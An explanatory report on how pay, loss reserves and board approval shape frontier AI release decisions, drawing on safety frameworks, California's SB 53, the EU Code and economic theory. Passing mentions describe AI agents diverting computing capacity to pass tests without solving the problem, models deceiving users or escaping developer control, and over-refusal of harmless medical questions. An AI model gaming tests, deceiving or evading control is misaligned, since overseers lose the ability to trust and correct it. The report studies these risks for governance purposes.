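# Internal governance mechanisms that limit risky deployment decisions at frontier AI developers

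## How a frontier AI release is decided, and who bears the risk

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. When a developer finishes a model, it must decide whether to release it immediately, delay its release, restrict access to it, or withhold it. This release decision affects many people who have no part in it, because the same model may both speed up medical research and help someone break into a hospital's computers.

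Internal governance mechanisms are arrangements inside a company that shape release decisions. Three have a long history in banks and other firms: the design of decision-makers' pay, money held in reserve against losses, and the board of directors' right to approve or block a decision. At an AI developer, their purpose would be to curb excessive risk-taking, which means taking risks whose expected harm to society exceeds their expected benefit. They can also cause excessive caution, which means refusing risks that are worth taking by the same measure. Excessive caution is harder to notice, because the people who would have gained from a model never learn what they missed.

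Under California's SB 53 (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on the few large frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The EU counterpart is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that deals with the most advanced models. The experts who led its drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the obligations it covers.

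### From training to rollout

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. The research organisation METR counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of which included conditions under which the company would halt its plans to deploy a model. Names and details vary, but the steps leading to a release are roughly the same.

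Training takes weeks or months, and testing starts before it ends. Companies that sign the EU Code promise quick evaluations at set points during training, such as after a given amount of computing. Some capabilities are dangerous even in an unreleased model, since a thief might copy it or staff might lose control of it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development if the model reaches "Critical", whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

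Staff then run fuller tests to measure how much the model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and how far it could automate AI research. These are the dangers that METR found most often in the frameworks. Testers have to try hard to draw out everything the model can do, because a determined user may get it to do something it failed to do in a careless test. Other tests cover the model's conduct, such as whether it deceives users or goes beyond its instructions. Staff and outsiders also test the safeguards by trying to break them.

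The results then go into a written assessment. OpenAI writes one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and some internal ones, and explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. It analyses a new model separately if that model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Many models can therefore be released between Risk Reports with a system card, which describes the model and its test results.

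The next step is a recommendation. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reads both reports and judges how much risk remains. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues, usually joined by some trusted outsiders, look for gaps in it.

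Executives decide whether to release a frontier model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment and on any deployment plan that relies on it.

The board of directors may become involved at this point, but often only to review what the executives have done. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the leadership's decisions. Anthropic's board receives each Risk Report after the executives have approved it, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with the power to elect directors. Both must give their own approval only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

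After deciding to release a model, a company can still do so in stages. It opens the model to a small group, or puts out a weaker version, and widens access if nothing alarming happens. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing small versions first and the largest one months later. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the model. California requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Signatories of the EU Code also promise to redo their assessment when new facts seriously weaken the case that the risks were acceptable, so the same executives may have to reconsider a release weeks after approving it.

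### Release, delay, restrict or withhold

Release decisions are rarely a plain yes or no. After a bad test result, developers usually delay the release while engineers add safeguards and testers repeat the tests. Under the EU Code's procedure, a signatory that finds the risks unacceptable likewise adds protections and assesses the model again from the start.

A company can restrict a release in several ways. It can serve the model from its own computers, which lets it check who the users are, refuse some requests and shut off access later. It can't do any of this once it has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, because anyone with a copy can run and alter it. It can also set different restrictions for different users. Anthropic, for example, runs automatic filters that block requests related to biological weapons, but exempts trusted users from some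 of these filters. A company may also give a model only to outside testers, which California law doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

A developer can also withhold a finished model, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. But the company may still use a withheld model itself. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, with or without a public release, and Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected the most advanced systems to be used this way first. They reasoned that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labour, so a model that can do part of their job is very valuable internally. They added that the leading company can use such a model to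 extend its lead, and that not releasing it keeps competitors from using it too.

An internal model may have fewer safeguards than a public one and more access to sensitive systems, and outsiders may not know it exists. Withholding a model from release is therefore the cautious option only if the company is also careful about how it uses the model internally.

### Who gains and who loses

Shareholders own the company, and the price of their shares rises when investors expect higher profits. A successful release therefore makes shareholders richer, while a long delay may lose the company customers. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but do not owe the company's debts. If a model causes more damage than the company can pay for, shareholders do not have to cover the rest.

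Executives have salaries, shares and reputations at stake. A popular model can make a chief executive rich, and a disaster can end their career, though they usually keep what they have already earned from their salary and share sales. Many employees are in a similar position, because technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares or stock options. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. An option to buy at $50 brings a gain of $30 if the share rises to $80. If the share falls to $20, the option is worthless, and the holder loses no more on it if the company collapses. The engineers who test a model and the specialists who write the risk report may also hold options, in which case they too profit from a commercially successful release.

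Directors usually work part-time, and they can replace the chief executive. They owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty in its interest rather than their own. In an ordinary company, this mostly means the financial interest of shareholders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose, which directors must weigh against profit. Anthropic is one, and its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The public purpose gives directors room to turn down a profitable release, but it doesn't let the public force them to. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance that purpose against profit.

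Customers gain a better tool and can sometimes build a whole product on it. They also bear the risk that the tool will make mistakes or be withdrawn suddenly, but they at least have a contract and can switch providers.

The rest of the public has no contract with the company. People benefit when a model makes medicine or software cheaper or better, even if they never use the model, and the company captures only part of that value. The public also bears the worst of the possible harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident involving, for example, expert help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The victims would probably have no dealings with the company, and if they sued afterwards, they could recover only what the company and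 its insurers were able to pay.

### Three tools and where they act

Pay is the governance mechanism that acts earliest. It can influence anyone whose judgment feeds into the release decision, from the tester who decides whether to run one more experiment to the chief executive who approves the release. For example, a company might hold back part of a bonus for several years and cancel it if the model turns out to have done serious harm.

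A loss-absorbing reserve is money or capital that a company must keep available to cover losses, ideally in proportion to the risk it takes. Banks are subject to similar rules. At an AI developer, a riskier release would require a larger reserve, which would make the release look less profitable to the executives deciding on it. After the release, the reserve would be available to compensate anyone it harmed.

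Board approval comes after executives decide to release a model and before the rollout. An approval right means the release cannot go ahead until the board, or another named body, consents, whereas a veto means it goes ahead unless that body acts to stop it.

### Why the company's own rules matter where there is law

Companies' voluntary safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that because frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, SB 53 relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving public bodies the means to check.

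SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and which internal governance practices ensure this happens. The EU Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and it is more specific about internal organisation. Signatories assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risk across the levels of the company, and give the people responsible adequate resources. They also promise a healthy risk culture, one listed sign of which is that incentives for risk staff "discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking". Neither text prescribes a pay formula, a reserve or a board vote. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match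 both texts, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

Timing matters as much as expertise, because under both SB 53 and the Code the company decides before the authority reads its reasons. Under SB 53, the developer publishes its risk summary before or at release. Under the Code, it gives the EU's AI Office a full report by the time the model reaches the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. The gap is wider for internal use. California receives a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company proposes, and by then staff may have been working with a model for weeks.

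In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for its caution but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A government could make the final decision instead, but it would still depend heavily on the company for information about what the model can do, at least until it had its own testers with equal access. To decide on internal use, it would first have to know that the model existed.

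## Why firms take too much risk, and why they sometimes take too little

Because the company decides before the authorities read its reasons, much depends on whether the right decision is also in the company's interest. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly in banks and factories, and have found reasons why firms may take too much risk or too little.

### Approving the harmful and delaying the useful

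A drug regulator can approve a drug that harms people, or hold back one that would have helped them. Thalidomide is the usual example of approving too easily. Around 1960, doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and thousands of babies were born with missing or shortened limbs as a result. The US Food and Drug Administration withheld approval, and the United States had few cases.

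People can also die because a useful product is delayed. Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and the regulator spends two years on extra trials that turn up nothing new. About 2,000 people die who would have lived, but nobody can say which patients they were. Officials are more likely to face a public inquiry for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one, so they have a personal reason to prefer delay.

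More testing makes it less likely that a harmful drug is approved, but it also delays every useful one. Trials should stop when another month of testing would do more harm by delaying treatment than it would prevent. The same tradeoff applies to testing an AI model, but unlike a drug regulator, an AI developer earns money by approving its own product. We therefore can't predict how developers will behave from drug regulators' tendency towards caution.

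### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A developer has finished a model and is choosing between three options:

- **Release now.** The company gains $4 billion. Society gains $8 billion, which includes the company's $4 billion. There is a 2% chance that the model causes $500 billion of harm.
- **Delay for safety work.** The company gains only $2 billion, because competitors win some of its customers. Society gains $7 billion, and the chance of disaster falls to 0.5%.
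- **Withhold.** Nobody gains or loses anything.

The company can pay at most $100 billion, and the courts would hold it liable for harm up to that sum. The expected value of each option is its gain minus the probability of disaster times the loss. In billions of dollars:

| Option | Value to society | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 8 − (2% × 500) = −2 | 4 − (2% × 100) = +2 |
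| Delay | 7 − (0.5% × 500) = +4.5 | 2 − (0.5% × 100) = +1.5 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

Delay is best for society, but the company does best by releasing now. Compared with delaying, releasing now makes the company $0.5 billion better off and society $6.5 billion worse off. Its executives needn't be reckless or dishonest to make this choice, and they may know that the chance of disaster is 2%.

To put this generally, let S be society's gain from an option, B the company's own gain, p the probability of disaster, H the harm, and L the most the company would have to pay. When H is larger than L:

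Value to society = S − pH

Value to the company = B − pL

Company's value minus society's value = p(H − L) − (S − B)

Here p(H − L) is the expected harm the company won't pay for, and S − B is the benefit it can't collect. If the company releases now, the unpaid harm is $8 billion and the uncollected benefit is $4 billion, so it overvalues releasing now by $4 billion. If it delays, the figures are $2 billion and $5 billion, so it undervalues delaying by $3 billion.

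A similar rule applies to the choice between two options. Suppose the riskier option adds ΔB to the company's gain, ΔS to society's gain and Δp to the probability of disaster. The company prefers that option when ΔB > Δp × L, but society benefits from it only when ΔS > Δp × H. The company takes too much risk when the first condition holds and the second doesn't, and too little when only the second holds. In the example, releasing now instead of later brings the company an extra $2 billion and raises its expected payment by $1.5 billion. Society gains an extra $1 billion, but expected harm rises by $7.5 billion.

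A company that had to pay for all the harm would be too cautious, because it collects only part of the benefit. If it were liable for the full $500 billion, releasing now would be worth −$6 billion to the company and delaying would be worth −$0.5 billion. It would therefore withhold the model, and society would lose the $4.5 billion that a delayed release would have brought. The company chooses delay only if it expects a disaster to cost it between about $133 billion and $400 billion. It releases too early if it expects a lower cost and withholds the model if it expects a higher one.

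### Risk-shifting

Risk-shifting means choosing a gamble because its gains go to the owners while others bear part of its losses. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, argued that nobody lends $100 million to a firm whose owner has put in only $10,000 because such an owner would favour long shots. The owner would keep most of the winnings from a successful long shot, while the lenders would bear most of the loss from a failed one.

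Risk-shifting can occur even between two projects with the same average payoff. The owners of an indebted company receive whatever remains after it repays its debts, and limited liability means they never receive less than zero. Their shares therefore pay off like a stock option. If a project has a wider spread of outcomes, the owners gain more when it goes well, while the lenders bear the extra losses when it goes badly. An owner can gain by promising lenders the safer project, borrowing the money and then switching to the riskier one. Lenders who anticipate the switch pay less for the company's debt, so the owner bears its expected cost.

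*Bank Governance* (Becht, Bolton and Roell, 2026) gives a numerical example. A bank has assets of $30 and debts of $30, so its shares are worth nothing if it closes today. It can spend $10 on a project that has a 10% chance of returning $80 and otherwise returns nothing. If the project succeeds, the bank has $100, repays its $30 of debt and leaves $70 for the owners. If it fails, the bank has $20 left and its creditors lose $10. On average, the owners gain $7 and the creditors lose $9. The project therefore has an expected loss of $2, but the owners will want it because they lose nothing if it fails.

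The temptation to take too much risk grows as a firm gets closer to insolvency. In the American savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, troubled lenders invested heavily in junk bonds, which pay high interest because the borrower may well default. Depositors had little reason to withdraw their money because the government insured it, and these investments greatly increased the eventual cost to taxpayers.

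An AI developer that raises most of its money from shareholders has few lenders to exploit, but the public is in some ways like a lender on worse terms. People bear part of the loss if a model causes a disaster, yet they receive no interest for taking that risk, cannot set loan conditions, and cannot move their money elsewhere.

Becht and colleagues argue that private contracts cannot settle the conflict between a bank and society, which remains even if the bank is run perfectly for its owners and creditors taken together. The 325 American banks that failed in the crisis of 2007–2010 cost the deposit insurance fund $79.3 billion, and the wider economy suffered as well.

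### Harm beyond what a firm can pay

The usual remedy for harm to outsiders is a lawsuit. A company that expects to compensate its victims has a reason to avoid hurting them, but only up to the amount it can pay. A company that could not pay in full is called judgment-proof. Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

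The electricity company can go wrong in two ways: it may build a plant that nobody should build, and it may then spend too little on running it safely. Suppose a project brings the firm a benefit b, safety precautions cost x, and p(x) is the chance of an accident given those precautions. If the firm cares only about averages, it should go ahead when b > x + p(x)H. It will actually go ahead when b > x + p(x)L, which is an easier test to pass because L is smaller than H. (Shavell uses different letters.)

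How much care a judgment-proof firm takes depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In Shavell's model, firms under this rule take more care the more assets they have, and those with very little take none. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. This encourages more care, because proper precautions free the firm from liability altogether instead of just making an accident less likely. A firm may therefore take proper care even when it couldn't pay for all the harm an accident would cause. But a careful firm also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may carry on an activity that does more harm than good.

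The negligence rule works this well in the model because the court knows how much care is proper. Actual courts have little experience judging how much testing a frontier AI model needs, so a developer can't be sure which precautions would protect it from liability.

Judgment-proof firms also have less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay.

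Friedman (2025) applied this argument to AI developers in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. He argued that no AI company could pay on its own for a catastrophe the size of Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

This argument is stronger for some developers than for others. Google DeepMind's parent company could pay far more in damages than a young independent developer could. But a high share price adds less to a company's ability to pay than it seems to, because the price would probably collapse after the disaster that led to the claims.

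### Low liability and unchecked AI agents

A company that could pay may still never have to. Victims may be unable to trace their losses to a model, or the law may not make its developer responsible. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that low liability leads firms to deploy too much AI with too little checking. Their model concerns companies that use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Each company chooses how many agents to run and how much to spend on verification, meaning checks that the agents did what people wanted. In simplified form:

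Profit = revenue − cost of verification − cost of computing − ℓX

X is the amount of unverified risk, and ℓ is what each unit of it costs the company through lawsuits, insurance premiums, regulation or a damaged reputation. Catalini and colleagues calculate X by multiplying the amount of work that agents do, the share of it that nobody reliably checks, and a measure of how far the agents' goals depart from human intentions. A company that doubles the number of its agents while checking the same share of their work therefore doubles X.

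If ℓ is high, the company has a reason to pay for checks, and that reason grows stronger with more agents. If ℓ is close to zero, spending on verification falls towards the minimum. The company then runs large numbers of unchecked agents and keeps the savings, while everyone else bears the risk of a rare disaster. A company also has less reason to check better-behaved agents, since each unchecked one does less damage on average.

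Catalini and colleagues describe this part of their paper as a sketch, with the full formal treatment to follow. They don't estimate how low liability is in practice or how strongly companies respond to it. The direction of their result follows almost immediately from the assumption that a company counts only the costs it pays. The size of the problem depends on ℓ, which will be higher for a hospital that patients can sue than for a company whose mistakes do a little harm to each of millions of people.

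### Managers with everything in one firm

An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies loses little when one fails, but that company's chief executive may lose their job, their reputation and most of their wealth. If a project is equally likely to make $300 million or lose $200 million, it makes $50 million on average, so the investor wants the company to go ahead. A chief executive who would be fired after a loss may still turn it down. In the 1970s and 1980s, theorists including Smith and Stulz argued that managers might take less risk than shareholders want.

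This is hard to test, because a company that takes few risks may simply have few worth taking. Gormley and Matsa (2014), in a draft of *Playing it Safe*, addressed this problem by studying laws that many American states passed in the 1980s to make hostile takeovers more difficult. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes and usually replaces them, so the threat of one puts pressure on managers to serve shareholders. The laws applied to companies incorporated in the state, but many companies operate in a different state. Gormley and Matsa could therefore take companies operating in the same state and industry, only some of which had gained protection, and compare how the two groups changed after a law took effect. A local recession would affect both groups, so it could not explain a difference between them.

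Managers who had gained protection took less risk. Their companies' share prices became about 5% less volatile, their cash holdings rose by 13%, and they made 27% more acquisitions than the comparison companies. Two-thirds of the extra acquisitions took the company into a new industry, which spreads risk. The acquisitions hurt shareholders. When a protected company announced one, its shares lost 1.2% on average relative to what investors would otherwise have expected.

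The increase in acquisitions came at companies with more debt and less cash coming in, where failure was a greater danger, and at companies where managers owned a larger stake. It was strongest among chief executives under 55, who had more of their careers to lose. A wish to run a bigger company doesn't fit this pattern well, because the managers with the most spare cash should then have bought the most. Laziness can't explain the increase either, since buying companies takes effort. The figures are from the draft, but the final article, Gormley and Matsa's *Playing it safe* (2016), reaches the same conclusion.

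Gormley and Matsa's *Growing out of trouble* studied companies whose workers had been exposed to substances newly found to cause cancer, and which could therefore expect lawsuits. These companies tended to buy large, unrelated businesses that generated a lot of cash, again at their shareholders' expense. *A View Inside Corporate Risk Management* asked managers why their firms protect themselves against losses, and concluded that the managers' personal dislike of risk plays a key role.

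But these studies measure caution against what shareholders want, and shareholders may want too much risk. Becht and colleagues argue that strong shareholder influence makes banks more dangerous, because shareholders gain from risks that creditors and taxpayers pay for. This is consistent with Gormley and Matsa's finding that companies took less risk once shareholders had less power over managers. Whether this reduction in risk is good depends on how much of the potential loss would have fallen on other people.

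In the worked example, a moderate amount of personal fear can also offset the company's inability to pay. Suppose the executives dread the ruin of their company so much that they treat a $100 billion loss as if it were $200 billion. Releasing now is then worth nothing to them and delay is worth $1 billion, so they delay, which is best for society. If they treat the loss as $500 billion, they withhold the model, which is too cautious.

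It would be unwise to rely on executives' fear of disaster to limit risk, because the disasters that would ruin them may not be the ones that would do the most harm to the public. The companies facing cancer lawsuits didn't make anyone safer by buying unrelated businesses, although they may have had more money to compensate their workers as a result. Executives at an AI developer may also decide that falling behind a competitor is the greater danger to their careers.

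### Debt overhang

Existing debt can stop a company from making a good investment. Suppose a company has no assets and owes its lenders $50 million, and its owners could put in $30 million to create a product worth $60 million. The product would be worth $30 million more than it costs. But the lenders would take the first $50 million, leaving the owners with $10 million, less than they put in, so the owners would refuse to invest.

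Debt overhang occurs when a firm's existing debt leads its owners to pass up sound investments. Myers described it in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, a 1976 working paper published in 1977. If V is the value of the investment, I its cost and P the payment promised to lenders, owners and lenders together gain when V > I. Owners who must put up the money themselves will invest only when V > I + P, so they pass up any project whose value lies between I and I + P.

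Lenders can't easily prevent this by requiring the company to make every worthwhile investment. The managers may be the only people who know what a project is worth, and Myers noted that they can deliberately understate its value. Becht and colleagues see debt overhang in the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Its chief executive had many chances to raise money from shareholders in the year before it failed, but waited until June 2008 and then raised too little.

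The owners of an indebted company keep only what is left after it pays its debts, so they want projects that have some chance of paying far more than the company owes. The company may therefore refuse a safe project with a good expected return and accept a long shot with a bad one.

An AI developer that underinvests may cut back on safety as well as on risky projects. Myers counted maintenance, research and staff training among the spending that debts can discourage, and the same reasoning applies to safety testing. A developer deep in debt, or facing huge claims after an accident, might release fewer new products but also do less to make its existing ones safe.

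### Benefits that the company cannot charge for

A developer captures only part of the value of its model, so it may turn down a release that would be good for society. This matters most when the possible harm is small enough for the company to pay in full. Suppose a medical advice feature would bring the company $0.1 billion and society $0.5 billion, with a 10% chance of $2 billion in harm. The expected harm is $0.2 billion. On average, society would gain $0.3 billion but the company would lose $0.1 billion, so the company would leave the feature out.

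Safety work, too, can have benefits that are hard to charge for, and in this case companies take more risk as a result. Friedman points out that once a developer releases a tool for keeping AI systems under control, other companies may easily copy it, so the developer struggles to profit from it even if it is very valuable to society. Catalini and colleagues say the same of verification, which produces methods and knowledge that spread to other companies. In the worked example, delaying might teach the company something that makes its competitors' models safer as well. That would make delay more valuable to society without giving the company any more reason to choose it.

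### Which way the bias runs for AI developers

By the formula in the worked example, a company overvalues a release when the expected harm it won't pay for is larger than the benefit it can't collect, that is, when p(H − L) > S − B. In the example, an immediate release meets this condition if the chance of disaster is above 1%.

The same company can therefore take too much risk with some dangers and too little with others. A developer can pay for the harm from most everyday mistakes, such as a wrong answer about tax, and it may be too cautious about them because it receives only part of the benefit of right answers. It could not pay for the harm from a pandemic, so it may be too willing to risk causing one. For example, a company might make its model refuse harmless medical questions and still release it despite a small chance of enormous harm.

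Much of the disagreement is about p and H. Someone who thinks a release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $500 billion disaster should worry mainly about lost benefits, while someone who puts the chance at 2% should worry about developers moving too fast. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that AI causes an extinction-level event. That figure covers AI as a whole, so it is weak evidence about any single release, but it suggests that many experts don't regard the danger as negligible.

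Friedman concludes that firms take too much risk, as do Catalini and colleagues. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, reaches a more mixed conclusion in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). The paper models firms that let AI agents decide how to use the firms' computing capacity. The agents may divert some of it from useful work, for example to pass a test without solving the underlying problem. More diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely.

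Market prices restrain the agents to some extent. When the agents divert more capacity, companies want fewer workers and wages fall. Useful AI work then becomes more profitable, and the model assumes the agents care partly about profit. But investors still ignore what their own AI adds to the shared risk, and in an economy with a single industry they may build too much AI.

With two industries, the result can reverse. In Pinter's example, one makes software and the other makes devices. More AI in the device industry leads to more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Agents in the software industry then do more useful work, and total diversion falls. Investors in devices don't take this benefit into account, so they build too little AI. The effect disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

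Pinter's two-industry example shows that markets need not always produce too much AI. It is weaker evidence about release decisions, because Pinter studies investment in computing capacity and built the example to show that underinvestment is possible. The argument that firms take too much risk is strongest for models that could cause far more harm than their developers could pay for, and developers wrote their safety frameworks for such models.

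## How pay encourages or restrains risk-taking

The calculations so far treated the company as a single decision-maker. In practice, a few executives decide on a release, and what they stand to gain or lose depends largely on how the company pays them. The form of their pay can give them the same bias as the company, strengthen that bias, or make them more cautious.

### Shares

Companies pay executives in shares so that they gain and lose money along with shareholders. An executive on a fixed salary might neglect the business or turn down worthwhile risks. But an executive who owns shares also comes to share the shareholders' view of risk. In the worked example, releasing the model now is worth $2 billion to the company and delaying is worth $1.5 billion. For an executive who owns 0.1% of the company, those amounts are $2 million and $1.5 million, so the executive makes the same harmful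 choice as the company would.

Some American savings and loan associations have shareholders, while others belong to their members. Becht and colleagues cite several studies which found that the member-owned associations took significantly less risk.

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 provided another test. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) calculated how many dollars the chief executive of each of 95 large American banks would have gained from a 1% rise in the bank's share price at the end of 2006. Banks whose chief executives stood to gain more did worse. An increase of one standard deviation in that gain, roughly a typical difference between banks, was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007–2008.

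The chief executives apparently didn't see the crisis coming. The median executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay, and over three-quarters reported selling no shares during the crisis. On average they lost $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that the executives had probably taken risks they thought were good for shareholders, and that these had turned out badly.

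This correlation comes from a single crisis, so it doesn't show that share ownership caused the losses. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that executives will be careful enough if they have a lot of their own money in the company, since they can only be careful about dangers they recognise.

Executives may also have taken much of their money out before a risk goes wrong. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) found that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers came out well ahead over the eight years to the banks' collapse in 2008, despite the common belief that the banks' heads had lost almost everything. The executives lost fortunes on the shares they still held, but since 2000 they had together received about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman from cash bonuses and share sales. These totals were far more than their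 shares had been worth at the start of the period.

Both sets of figures can be right, because one starts in 2006 and the other in 2000. An executive who loses $30 million in a crash may still have profited from years of taking the risks that led to it. Bhagat and Bolton (2011), who studied financial institutions from 2000 to 2008, agreed with Bebchuk and colleagues and disputed that the losses came from unforeseen risk. They proposed paying senior bankers' bonuses only in shares and options that the bankers can't sell or exercise until two to four years after leaving office. This would stop executives from cashing out before a collapse, but they would still want to take whatever risks shareholders wanted.

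### Options

Options reward volatility because their holders share in large gains but not in large losses. Suppose an executive can choose between two plans. Under the cautious plan, the share price is equally likely to end up at $60 or $40. Under the bold plan, it is equally likely to end up at $90 or $10.

| | Cautious plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average share price | $50 | $50 |
| Average gain from an option to buy at $50 | $5 | $20 |
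| Average gain from an option to buy at $10 | $40 | $40 |

A shareholder who cares only about the average outcome has no reason to prefer either plan. Someone with an option to buy at $50 expects to gain four times as much from the bold plan as from the other. But someone with an option to buy at $10 also has no reason to prefer either, because even the worst outcome leaves the price at $10 or above. An option that is far in profit therefore works much like a share.

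In the worked example, options would strengthen the executive's bias toward releasing now. Suppose the executive receives 0.1% of the company's gain if all goes well and nothing if there is a disaster. Releasing now is worth 98% of $4 million, or $3.92 million, while delaying is worth 99.5% of $2 million, or $1.99 million. Releasing now instead of delaying therefore gains the executive over $1.9 million, compared with $0.5 million with shares.

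Real executives don't always respond this way, since they may dislike risk, and a large holding of valuable options gives them more to protect. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that banks whose chief executives' pay rose more with volatility did worse in the crisis. One possible reason is that only 12% of the chief executives' options were out of the money (the share price was below the price at which they could buy) at the end of 2006. That share had risen to about 70% by the end of 2008.

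The effects of pay on risk-taking are also hard to measure outside banking, because a company's riskiness influences how it pays its executives. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to get around this problem. Shue and Townsend used the timing of multi-year pay plans, which give executives large batches of new options in some years and not in others. They found that more options led to more volatile share prices, mainly because companies borrowed more. Other researchers studied an accounting change that made options less attractive to companies. Some found that companies then took less risk, for instance by borrowing less, but Hayes and colleagues did not. De Angelis and colleagues consider the evidence on banks inconclusive.

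### Deferred pay

Deferred pay is pay that someone earns now and receives years later, often on conditions. If a company can cancel the pay when a decision turns out badly, whoever made it shares in losses that appear only after the bonus year ends.

How much pay has to be at stake? Suppose an executive receives a cash bonus of 0.1% of the company's gain, which is $4 million for releasing the model now, $2 million for releasing it after a delay and nothing for withholding it. The company also holds a sum D in deferred pay, which the executive forfeits if the model causes the disaster. In millions of dollars:

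| Option | Value to the executive |
|---|---|
| Release now | 4 − (2% × D) |
| Delay | 2 − (0.5% × D) |
| Withhold | 0 |

Delaying the release is better for an executive than releasing now if 1.5% of their stake is more than $2 million, which requires a stake above about $133 million. Delaying is better than withholding the model if 0.5% of their stake is less than $2 million, which requires a stake below $400 million. An executive with $50 million at stake would therefore release the model immediately, and one with $500 million at stake would never release it.

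To generalise, let s be the executive's share of the company's gain. Let B and p be the company's gain and the probability of disaster after a delay, and let ΔB and Δp be the extra gain and extra probability from releasing now. The executive chooses delay when D lies between these limits:

s × ΔB ÷ Δp < D < s × B ÷ p

The limits are one-thousandth of those in the earlier example, where the company chose to delay if it expected a disaster to cost it between $133 billion and $400 billion. An executive who receives a thousandth of the gain must therefore face a thousandth of the loss that would lead the company to delay.

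These sums are so large because the harm is so unlikely. A 2% chance of losing $10 million costs the executive only $200,000 on average, far less than an extra $2 million for releasing now. If the company discovers only half of disasters before it pays out the deferred money, the executive's chance of losing it halves, and the sums double to about $267 million and $800 million.

A company could also reduce the bonus. If the executive received 0.01% of the gain instead of 0.1%, the limits would fall to about $13 million and $40 million. Most people also fear losing their savings more than a calculation of averages would suggest. This lowers both limits further, but a company can't easily tell by how much.

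No single forfeiture amount suits every release. Suppose the executive stands to lose $200 million, enough to make delay the best choice in the earlier example. A smaller update would bring the company $0.1 billion and society $0.2 billion, with a 0.1% chance of $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $0.05 billion, so society would benefit from the update. But the executive would refuse to release it, because the expected forfeiture of $200,000 would exceed the $100,000 bonus. To avoid this excessive caution, the company would have to make the forfeiture smaller when the harm is smaller.

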